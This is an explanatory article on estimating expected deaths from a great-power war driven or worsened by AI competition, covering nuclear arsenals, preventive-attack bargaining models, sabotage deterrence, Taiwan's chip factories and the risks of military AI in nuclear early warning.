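# Death tolls of great-power war arising from competition over AI

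## What is being counted, and the parts of the estimate

A great-power war is a direct armed conflict between two or more of the world's strongest states, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. The Second World War, the deadliest so far, killed about 66 million people, according to *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Scholars of international relations have recently begun to study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the chance of another great-power war. Competition over AI might lead two governments to war, or AI might worsen a war that starts for other reasons.

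Any estimate of the deaths needs four things: the ways AI could lead to war, the probability of each kind of war, the number of people each would kill, and the share of those deaths attributable to AI.

The word "direct" excludes Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which has killed or wounded an estimated one million people by the same profile's count, because American and Russian forces have not fought each other there. A naval clash between American and Chinese ships that killed two thousand sailors would count as a great-power war. Few wars cause more than a million casualties, and 80,000 Hours expects that the next great-power war would probably stay below that number too, but the concern is with the minority of cases in which it would not.

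### Two kinds of war

An AI-triggered war is one that would not have begun without a dispute over AI or an act or error of an AI system. Suppose American intelligence agencies conclude that a Chinese training run will soon produce a system able to track submarines at sea, which would expose the most secure part of the American nuclear force. The United States launches a preventive attack, meaning one made while the attacker is still strong enough. It sabotages the power station that supplies the training site, killing sixty engineers. China responds by sinking an American destroyer, and the two navies go to war. This war counts as AI-triggered because neither side would have had a reason to shoot without the training run.

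An AI-accelerated war has causes other than AI, but AI makes it more likely, earlier, faster or deadlier. Suppose Chinese ships blockade Taiwan over a dispute that predates modern AI by decades. The opposing navies use software that picks targets and proposes responses within minutes. After a collision that diplomats might otherwise have had two days to settle, fighting spreads in one evening to air bases on both sides of the Pacific.

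The line between the two is less clear than the scenarios suggest. On 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American reconnaissance pilot strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Fighters from both sides took off, but he turned back in time. Suppose instead that an AI system had made the error and war had followed. Under the definition, that war is AI-triggered if it would not have begun without the error. But in a crisis that tense, something else might have started the war a week later, in which case the error only brought it forward. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the error, so the calculation below uses a share between none and all.

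Either kind of war could be catastrophic without causing human extinction. The 80,000 Hours profile puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and the chance that such a war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. These are one writer's judgements, but if they are right, fewer than one great-power war in sixteen would cause an existential catastrophe, even at the top of the range. Extinction would be rarer still, because the term also covers lasting damage to humanity's prospects. The most quoted famine estimate, more than 5 billion deaths after a war between the United States and Russia, would leave around 3 billion people alive. An estimate of expected deaths counts only people who would die in the war or its aftermath. It leaves out the generations that would never be born, which most writing on extinction treats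 as the greater loss.

### The basic formula

The expected deaths charged to AI equal the sum, over all the war scenarios, of the probability of each scenario times its deaths times the share of those deaths charged to AI. In symbols:

**E = Σᵢ (pᵢ × Dᵢ × sᵢ)**

The index *i* runs over the scenarios, such as a conventional war between the United States and China, the same war with a few nuclear detonations, and a full nuclear exchange. The scenarios must not overlap, or the sum counts the same deaths twice, and all the probabilities must refer to the same period. Each *D* is the sum of direct deaths and famine deaths. The share *s* is 1 for a war that AI alone brought about and smaller for a war that AI made somewhat more likely or more deadly. The rules for setting *s* are a separate topic.

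Some invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose a conventional war has a 4% probability over the period and would kill 2 million people, a nuclear war has a 0.4% probability and would kill 500 million, and a quarter of each is attributed to AI.

- Conventional war: 0.04 × 2,000,000 × 0.25 = 20,000 expected deaths.
- Nuclear war: 0.004 × 500,000,000 × 0.25 = 500,000 expected deaths.

The nuclear war is one-tenth as likely as the other war but accounts for 96% of the 520,000 expected deaths. That total is an average over possible futures, not a forecast. Under the same estimates, there is a more than 95% chance that neither war happens and the death toll is zero.

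The probability *p* is the probability of the war in the world as it is, with AI in it, and the share *s* then removes the part of the toll that would have occurred anyway. If someone uses only the extra probability that AI adds as *p*, they have already made that correction, and applying a share below 1 would make it twice.

The share could also be negative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that competition over AI could well start a war, but it also lists ways very capable AI might prevent one. AI could help monitor arms-control agreements, and it might be less prone to the misperceptions that lead human leaders into fighting. If those effects outweighed the dangers, AI would save lives in expectation and *E* would be negative.

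### How the deaths come about

Direct deaths are those from combat, blast, heat, prompt radiation (released in the first moments after a nuclear explosion) and local fallout. In a conventional war, nearly all direct deaths occur in combat or among civilians under bombardment. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes the sequence of effects from a nuclear explosion. Heat arrives first and can burn skin and ignite materials kilometres away. A shock wave then wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. If the weapon explodes at or near the ground, the fireball also draws up pulverised debris, which comes down within 24 hours as highly radioactive local fallout.

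Famine deaths are deaths from hunger after the war, mainly from crop losses. If fires in burning cities are intense enough, their soot rises above the weather into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out and it can stay for years. There it blocks sunlight, the land cools, harvests shrink, and people far from the fighting go short of food. Each step is uncertain, and the National Academies committee stresses that the uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. The committee ran no models of its own and did not cover fallout, so its report describes how the steps connect and where knowledge is limited but gives no death toll.

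People would also die because hospitals had no power, epidemics spread among refugees, or medicines stopped arriving. A toll that adds only direct and famine deaths leaves out these other deaths, which biases it downward.

How many people a given number of warheads would kill depends heavily on where they land. Counterforce targeting means aiming at the enemy's weapons and the bases that support them, such as missile silos, submarine ports, bomber airfields and command bunkers. Countervalue targeting means aiming at cities and industry. The choice affects both kinds of death. Attacks on hardened silos require explosions near the ground, which produce the most local fallout, but there is comparatively little around a silo to burn. Attacks on cities kill more people at once and ignite the fuel that makes soot. The categories overlap because ports, airfields and headquarters are often in or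 beside cities, so strikes aimed only at military targets may still destroy many cities. The National Academies committee asked for new scenarios with "a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets" for reasons like these.

A warhead's yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The most common American warhead, carried on submarines, yields 90 kilotons, and American yields range from 0.3 to 455. Russian long-range warheads range from 100 to 800 kilotons. Damage grows more slowly than yield because the area a blast flattens rises roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy. An 800-kiloton warhead releases over fifty times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb but flattens about fourteen times the area. The number of warheads and their targets are therefore a better guide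 to the likely death toll than total megatonnage.

### The arsenals

The yields above and the estimates below, which are for January 2026, come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes stored warheads that a state could still bring into use, and the last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

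| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | about 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | about 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |

The stockpile column is the relevant one for estimating a death toll, and the number of deployed warheads is a guide to what a state could fire in the first hours. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

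These are outside estimates, and they have become harder to make. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In March the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600, which is 200 above the SIPRI figure. The difference is small relative to Russia's arsenal but equals almost a third of China's. China's total is also the most likely to become outdated quickly. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes China's arsenal as the fastest-growing in the world, but adds that even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will be only about a quarter the size of the current US or Russian arsenal.

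States would probably fire only part of their arsenals. The National Academies committee considers the use of about half an arsenal more likely than the full use that some older studies assumed. It proposes four reference scenarios for future modelling: 2,000 warheads in a large exchange between major powers, 400 in a moderate one, 150 in a war between regional powers, and a single detonation.

### The wrong pair of countries

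Competition over AI is chiefly between the United States and China. The best-known death tolls for nuclear war come from models of wars between the United States and Russia and between India and Pakistan, so they are not direct estimates of deaths in a US-China war.

The stockpiles give a first idea of the size of a US-China nuclear war. The United States and Russia together hold 8,100 usable warheads, the United States and China 4,320, and India and Pakistan 360. A US-China war therefore lies somewhere between the two that researchers have studied most, but one cannot simply take a midpoint, because the American stockpile is about six times the Chinese one. If China fired half of its warheads, about 310 would be aimed at American and allied targets. Half of the American stockpile would be 1,850, though Washington would presumably hold many back to deter Russia. This suggests that a full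 US-China exchange would fall between the 400-warhead and 2,000-warhead scenarios, with most of the explosions in China. Within that wide range, the toll would depend on how many American weapons struck in or near Chinese cities and how well those cities burn, a point on which the National Academies committee found the data poor. Russia might also join in, which would make the models of larger wars relevant.

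The AI rivalry that makes the United States and China the important pair is open on the American side and harder to judge on the Chinese side. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues, who report both statements, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The United States restricts the advanced chips that China can buy, and in November 2026 it moved to limit Chinese use of such chips in overseas data centres as well. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi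 agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which cites the White House fact sheet. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers both to "any military decisions" and to "major" operations, which are very different promises. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

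If the channel and the November understanding work, they should make a war caused by a malfunction or a misread signal less likely. They do much less to prevent a government from starting a war because it fears its rival is about to gain a permanent lead, and 80,000 Hours points out that most wars have been started deliberately.

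## How competition over AI could start a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should almost always leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why a government might still expect to do better by fighting than by bargaining. The two sides may disagree about who would win, since each has reasons to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strengths. Or they may agree about who would win today but fight because one of them is growing stronger and nothing will hold it to today's settlement later. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that promises fail in this way when power shifts far enough and fast enough. Competition over AI could produce both causes of war, and most of the writing on it concerns the shift of power.

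### A shift of power in numbers

Suppose two states share control of something worth 100 units, such as influence over a region. If they fought today, the declining state would have a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 10 units from the fighting. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the declining state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the rising one. Any split that gives the declining state between 50 and 70 is better than war for both states, so a split of 60 to 40 keeps the peace.

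Now let the rising state be one year away from an AI system that would cut the declining state's chance of winning to 20%. Assume that settlements follow the odds of winning, so the declining state's share will drop to 20 and stay there. Assume also that the coming year counts for a tenth of the total value and all later years for the rest. The most that the rising state can offer is everything for one year, followed by a share of 20:

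0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28

That is less than 50, so the declining state attacks. War leaves the rising state with only 30, so it would willingly promise the declining state a permanent share of 50, but in a year it would have no reason to keep that promise.

In general, let *p* be the declining state's chance of winning now and *p′* its chance after the shift. Let *c* be its cost of war as a fraction of the stake, and *w* the weight of the time before the shift. Attacking pays if

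**p − c > w + (1 − w)p′**

With the numbers above, the declining state does better by attacking now if its later chance of winning would be below about 44%. A drop from 60% to 50% would not lead to war. The speed of the decline also matters. If the fall to 20% took twenty years, at two points a year, the rising state could offset each year's loss with concessions that year, and war would never be the better choice.

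Nuclear weapons make an attack less attractive. Suppose the rising state has an arsenal, and the attacker would lose 1,000 units in a retaliatory strike, ten times the whole stake. If *q* is the chance that an attack brings such a strike, attacking is worth 50 − 1,000*q*. This exceeds 28 only if *q* is below 2.2%, so the attacker's leaders would have to be about 98% sure that no nuclear retaliation would follow. The declining state's own arsenal also helps keep the peace. A rival cannot safely take very much from a state that could destroy its cities, so the declining state's share might fall only to 50, which would leave it no reason to attack.

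This assumes that the arsenals still work after the shift. Suppose the declining state's leaders instead believe that the new AI will neutralise their nuclear weapons and leave them at the mercy of an enemy, an outcome they value at −200. They would then prefer to attack now if *q*, the risk of nuclear retaliation, is below 25%. That threshold is more than ten times the risk they would accept if they expected their weapons to keep working.

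### Preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They work at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the finished report:

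- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including a conflict over the demands it would make once it was stronger

The numerical example does not include the last of these, because the rising state in it always exploits its advantage. A government that trusted its rival to stay moderate would have less reason to attack.

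According to the passages that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, infers that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become, which is the obvious way to prepare them for it, also instils the belief that makes a preventive attack attractive.

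Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive military action and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The finished report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions. Because "low" is not a number, it cannot be used directly as *p* in the formula for expected deaths.

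A plausible explanation for the second conclusion is that the state in the lead has better evidence and better weapons, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. Suppose the United States has had AGI for six months and China is about to catch up. American leaders have seen what the system can do, and it may have given them ways to attack with fewer losses. If the United States were instead six months away from AGI and China were further behind, Chinese leaders would have to risk a nuclear war based on a forecast about a machine that does not yet exist.

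Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it, and they find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in 1962, and they think a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's best systems were visibly undergoing an "intelligence explosion", with AI improving AI in ever faster cycles. The missing evidence would then appear suddenly, leaving little time to act on it.

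Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND, that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. The Cold War rivals, by contrast, reached a fairly stable balance only after long work on doctrine, diplomacy and contacts between their armed forces. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely for the lead in AI. He seemed to Rendall and colleagues to assume that China would not launch a preventive war while America built superintelligence.

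AI could also cause war by leading states to disagree about who would win. A rival's AI capability is harder to measure than its stock of planes and missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements as imprecise and often wrong. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. In the example above, suppose no shift is coming but each state thinks it has a 65% chance of winning. Each expects 65 − 10 = 55 from a war, and no division of 100 units can give both of them 55.

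### Sabotage that escalates

A government that fears a rival's AI programme could try to sabotage it rather than start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. States would begin with cyberattacks on data centres and could go on to bomb the centres or their power supply. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

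*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would be stabilising. If every government knows that rushing to build superintelligence will provoke sabotage, none has much reason to rush, and the powers can develop AI slowly and in view of one another. In bargaining terms, sabotage gives the declining state a far less destructive way than war to stop the shift of power. Nobody dies if the threat works, but if it fails and a state carries it out, the sabotage could start a war over AI.

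In the most detailed assessment, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming America leads.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only America had superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China would set American AI back at least half a year by sabotage | 60% |
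| If so, Washington would give way | 60% |

The product is about 25%, his estimate of the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, holds AI back. His numbers also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and Washington does not give way. That outcome could lead to a great-power war, but 17% is not the probability of war, because Washington might move its computers underground instead of shooting back, and cyberattacks alone might cause the delay. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects a fierce response.

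The death toll depends on how far the two sides escalate. Delaney ranks the options from least to most severe: cyberattacks, deniable sabotage such as cutting a data centre's cables, the murder of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, nuclear strikes on AI sites, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would burn out electronics across much of the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. The first steps would kill few people or none, so almost all the deaths would come from retaliation and what followed it.

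He expects China to escalate gradually, which would show that it was serious and leave time for talks. But Washington could mistake the early steps for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. And since data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, an attack on them could look like the start of a larger attack.

Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* contrasts the situation with a nuclear attack, where the victim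 can see the missiles coming, knows they mean ruin and can do equal damage in return. It is not even clear that superintelligence would give its owner a monopoly on power.

If leaders share these doubts, they will probably not attempt sabotage at all. The danger is greater if a government believes in MAIM, tries cyberattacks and finds that they delay a rival by only a few weeks. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. If they fail, the remaining options would kill people.

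### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan was a possible cause of war between the United States and China long before anyone needed its chips for AI. It now makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. They do not say exactly how, and how many of the deaths to attribute to AI depends partly on the mechanism.

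Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would be a weak motive on its own for China to invade, because the factories would be of little use without foreign partners. Brundage describes a supply chain in which American companies such as Nvidia work with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company ASML. An invader could expect to lose the foreign firms' cooperation even if the factories survived the fighting.

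Denying the chips to others is a more plausible aim. The United States already limits the advanced chips that China can buy, so a halt in Taiwanese production would probably hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones. If Beijing came to believe that an American company was a year from superintelligence, a blockade of Taiwan would slow that company down without attacking American territory. It would also serve China's decades-old aim of gaining control of Taiwan. The blockade would work as a preventive attack, although neither government would need to call it one.

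Taiwan's advanced chip factories also give the United States a stronger reason to defend the island. That could deter China from attacking, but if deterrence failed, it could draw the United States into a war it might otherwise have avoided. Both effects would weaken if chip companies built enough advanced factories elsewhere.

Most wars that began this way would be AI-accelerated, but the blockade in the example is harder to classify. If Beijing would have waited indefinitely had there been no American AI programme, the war is AI-triggered, even if every official statement about it concerns sovereignty. A war over Taiwan could also lead to the kind of sabotage involved in MAIM. Delaney expects that strikes on American data centres would seem much less extreme once the two countries were already fighting.

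### Wars among smaller states

The United States and China might also be drawn into somebody else's war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that research on AI and war has neglected this route. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in records going back to 1946. The cases that worry them include the South China Sea; India and Pakistan, which now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time; and Sudan, where six outside states are involved and Russian and American naval forces operate near each other.

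They identify three ways such wars could lead to a great-power war. Great powers could back opposite sides and end up fighting each other. Many small wars could together damage relations between the great powers, as disinformation spreads and weaker states change patrons. Or the wars could serve as testing grounds for military AI and speed up an arms race.

Kempkey and colleagues model direct escalation as the product of four terms: the rate of smaller wars, the share of those with great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that create serious pressure to escalate, and the share of those that nobody manages to calm down. They give no numbers. In an invented example, there are 60 smaller wars in a year, great powers are on opposing sides in 10% of them, 2% of those create serious pressure to escalate, and diplomats fail to defuse 10% of those.

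60 × 0.10 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.012

If diplomats defused nine crises in ten, there would be 0.012 great-power wars a year, or about one every 83 years. If they defused only eight in ten, the rate would double to 0.024, or about one every 42 years. When diplomats defuse most crises, a small drop in their success rate greatly increases the number of wars.

Kempkey and colleagues also see much of AI's influence here. During the Cold War, leaders typically had hours to decide, and they could deny involvement in a proxy war or restrain the forces they sponsored. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could erode all of these safeguards, and synthetic media could make messages between governments harder to trust. AI might also improve crisis management, and Kempkey and colleagues judge direct escalation only "somewhat likely" to become a greater risk. Their ratings cover the direction of the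 change, not its size.

They count no Cold War proxy conflicts that became great-power wars, and credit crisis management that succeeded, sometimes barely. That count depends on whether China was a great power in 1950. The Korean War began between two small states, and within months American and Chinese armies were fighting each other. If China qualifies, the historical rate is low but not zero, and Korea shows how quickly a local war can become a great-power war. Wars of this kind would nearly always count as AI-accelerated, because the local conflict comes first.

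### Doubts about a decisive lead

All these routes become more dangerous if leaders think AI could give one state a decisive lead over a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon, whose 1995 article began the modern bargaining account, doubts that it could in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that AGI is unlikely to help a state take much territory from a country with nuclear weapons, because neither side can easily escape the other's ability to destroy its cities and a threatened state has many countermeasures even without its own AGI.

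Fearon considers several hypothetical threats from AI. If AI might hack a country's nuclear command system, the country can disconnect that system from outside networks. If AI gave one side a perfect missile defence, the other could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AI could brainwash a country's leaders, he offers no remedy, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most pressing problems. He also argues that any intelligence has limits. No computer can predict the result of a coin that a general tosses in private. A first strike meant to disarm an enemy would have to work the first time, with a huge number of parts and no realistic test beforehand. Whether AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles depends partly on sensors, but even if it could, the attacker would still have only one untested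 attempt.

If he is right, the declining state's share in the numerical example never falls to 20, and it has much less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues reply that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

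The comparison is a good reason to avoid confidence, but not a reason to prefer a high probability to a low one. Fearon's case for deterrence also does not depend on a first strike being certain to fail. A government whose AI gave it a 90% chance of destroying every enemy warhead would still face a 10% chance of losing cities, far above the 2.2% that was enough to deter an attack in the example. The objection about unfounded fears is stronger, because leaders act on what they believe, and Fearon accepts that a faster arrival of AGI would increase the risk of panicked responses.

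Slow diffusion is another reason for doubt. A laboratory can build an AI system years before an army has bought, tested and learned to use the weapons that depend on it. If AI spreads through economies and armed forces at that pace, Clark notes, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. In the numerical example, it would lose two points a year rather than forty in one year. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could remove this protection, but only if it sped up the military use of AI as well as progress in the laboratory.

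Espionage could also erode a lead. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading AI companies are years away from reliable protection against sophisticated state attackers. If China can steal an American model soon after it is completed, it has less need to prevent its completion. The theft would not make the two sides equal, because China has fewer advanced chips to run the model on. But theft could also give the leading country a reason to attack. If it knows its secrets are leaking, it expects its monopoly to end soon, and Burdette and Demelash consider preserving a monopoly the likelier motive for an attack.

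AI might also help solve the bargaining problem. Sarah Kreps, in another of the RAND essays, argues that uncertainty about rivals is more dangerous than the capabilities themselves. She suggests that AGI could give governments shared forecasts of how a crisis might unfold, which would help when, for example, both sides think they have a 65% chance of winning. Her argument assumes that governments can observe one another's progress moderately well. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could end up at a disadvantage, and the states with the most to hide may be the ones whose openness would help most.

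Better forecasts cannot hold a state to a promise that it will later want to break, so the declining state needs some way to check or enforce the promise. Brundage thinks that this could start with computing power, because a few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres use noticeable amounts of electricity. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could ask a country to account for how it had used its chips and see how much computing was left unexplained. But a country can hide who controls a data centre, outsiders cannot easily see what the chips are doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Delaney mentions that Washington could instead build its AI models to refuse to help topple foreign governments, but he suspects that it would not want to restrict itself so much.

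Past arms-control agreements took years to negotiate and verify. An agreement on AI would therefore be most feasible if power shifted slowly, which is also when it would be least needed.

### Making an attack less worthwhile

Another approach is to make attacks less useful, since governments may never trust one another's promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI however it unfolds. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The paper does not present the plan as a way to win the race or to slow it down.

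The bargaining account gives some support to both parts. If data centres are spread out, well protected and backed up by other data centres, a preventive attack is harder to carry out and achieves less. Defences against AI-enabled weapons would reduce the harm to a state's prospects if its rival gets AGI first, so the state would have less reason to attack before that happens.

A government cannot fully follow both the proposal and MAIM, because MAIM depends on data centres remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney observes that a supporter of MAIM would want data centres in remote places, where sabotage kills fewer people, and would stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was going on. Moving from exposed data centres to protected ones is also risky, because a rival that sees its chance of successful sabotage disappearing has a reason to act before the work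 is finished.

Protecting American data centres also does little to prevent the attack that Burdette and Demelash think relatively more likely, in which the United States gets AGI first and attacks Chinese targets to preserve its monopoly. The part of Frelinger and Mueller's proposal on countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces is more useful here, because the United States would have less reason to strike first if it felt able to live with a Chinese AGI.

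## How military AI could turn a crisis nuclear

Whether a war between nuclear powers became nuclear, be it a war over AI or over Taiwan, would depend on what leaders believed during the fighting, how long they had to decide, and whether they expected their own weapons to survive. AI could affect all three through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of satellites, radars, command posts, communication links and people that a state uses to detect an attack, order a launch and prevent an unauthorised one. Outside NC3, AI could also affect a crisis through faster conventional strikes, hacking, and better ways of finding hidden missiles.

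In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke distinguish escalation that a government chooses because it sees an advantage from escalation that nobody intends. A government may act on false information, human and technical errors may combine to launch weapons without a properly informed decision, or a third party may set off a war between two states by interfering with the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) of one of them.

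### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He was right, although he later said he had been far from certain. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

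Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. Nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war. But the incident shows the order of steps in a nuclear warning: a sensor detects something, software interprets it, an officer judges the result, and a second kind of sensor confirms or contradicts it before leaders decide.

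AI could have helped or harmed at the second step. A better image classifier might have recognised the reflection and never raised the alarm, but a different one might have made its own mistake and reported the wrong result with 99% confidence to an officer who had seen it be right a thousand times. People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. Petrov's distrust of his equipment protected him from this bias, but an officer with a much more reliable system would distrust it less.

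### Early warning

Militaries want AI for sensor fusion, in which software combines satellite images, radar tracks and other intelligence into a single assessment. A false alarm would get through only if the software misread something unusual and the people and sensors meant to catch the error missed it. The software is most likely to fail on events unlike its training data, and no developer has data from a real nuclear attack.

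The main technical safeguard is to require agreement between sensors that work on different principles, such as satellites that detect heat and radars that detect objects in flight. Suppose a hypothetical warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. False alarms are then about a hundred times as common as true ones, so the chance that missiles are coming when the alarm sounds is only about 1%. If a second, equally accurate system also raises the alarm, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the chance rises to about 99%.

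Sensor fusion could weaken this safeguard without anyone noticing, because software that interprets both sets of data may make the same mistake in each. Suppose one in ten of the first system's false alarms came with a false alarm from the second. The chance of an attack when both systems raised an alarm would then be only 9%, but officers trained before the change would still treat the two alarms as near proof.

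Tension makes any alarm more convincing. If leaders already put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand, a single alarm raises it to 91%. A glitch that officers would dismiss in a quiet year could therefore lead to a launch during a war over Taiwan. Keeping the two sensors' data separate until a person has seen both would preserve much of the protection they provide, but would be somewhat slower.

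### Advice to leaders

A president or general secretary could also receive options that an AI system helped write. For this to cause a launch, the system would have to give bad advice, the staff would have to pass it on, and the leader would have to follow it. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a leader is very unlikely to follow such advice, because politicians have great confidence in their own judgement. Disagreement among advisers is a further safeguard.

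But the leader may not know that some of the advice came from a language model. An analyst might use one to summarise intercepted messages, and a planner might use one to draft a list of responses. By the time the list reaches the leader, it carries the names of human officials. If several agencies rely on the same model, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because one flaw in the model could mislead them all, just as one software fault could affect two sensors that share the same code.

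Lack of time makes this worse. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas proposed, and that American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options of the Cuban Missile Crisis in its first days and later dropped them. An AI system that produces a complete, well-argued plan in thirty seconds would often supply the first idea.

### Faster conventional strikes

Armed forces already use AI to find targets for conventional weapons. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, according to AI Frontiers. That is about one every four minutes. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but a campaign at that pace against China could provoke a nuclear response.

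Conventional strikes could hit something that the enemy's nuclear forces need. Maas and colleagues note that China has dual-use weapons on land and at sea, so an attack on what looks like a conventional missile unit might destroy nuclear missiles. Beijing could conclude that the United States was disarming it before a nuclear attack. Commanders can guard against this with lists of forbidden targets and a rule that political leaders must approve certain strikes. These safeguards work only if people know which targets are dual-use and have time to check, and an officer who approves a target every four minutes has little time to find out.

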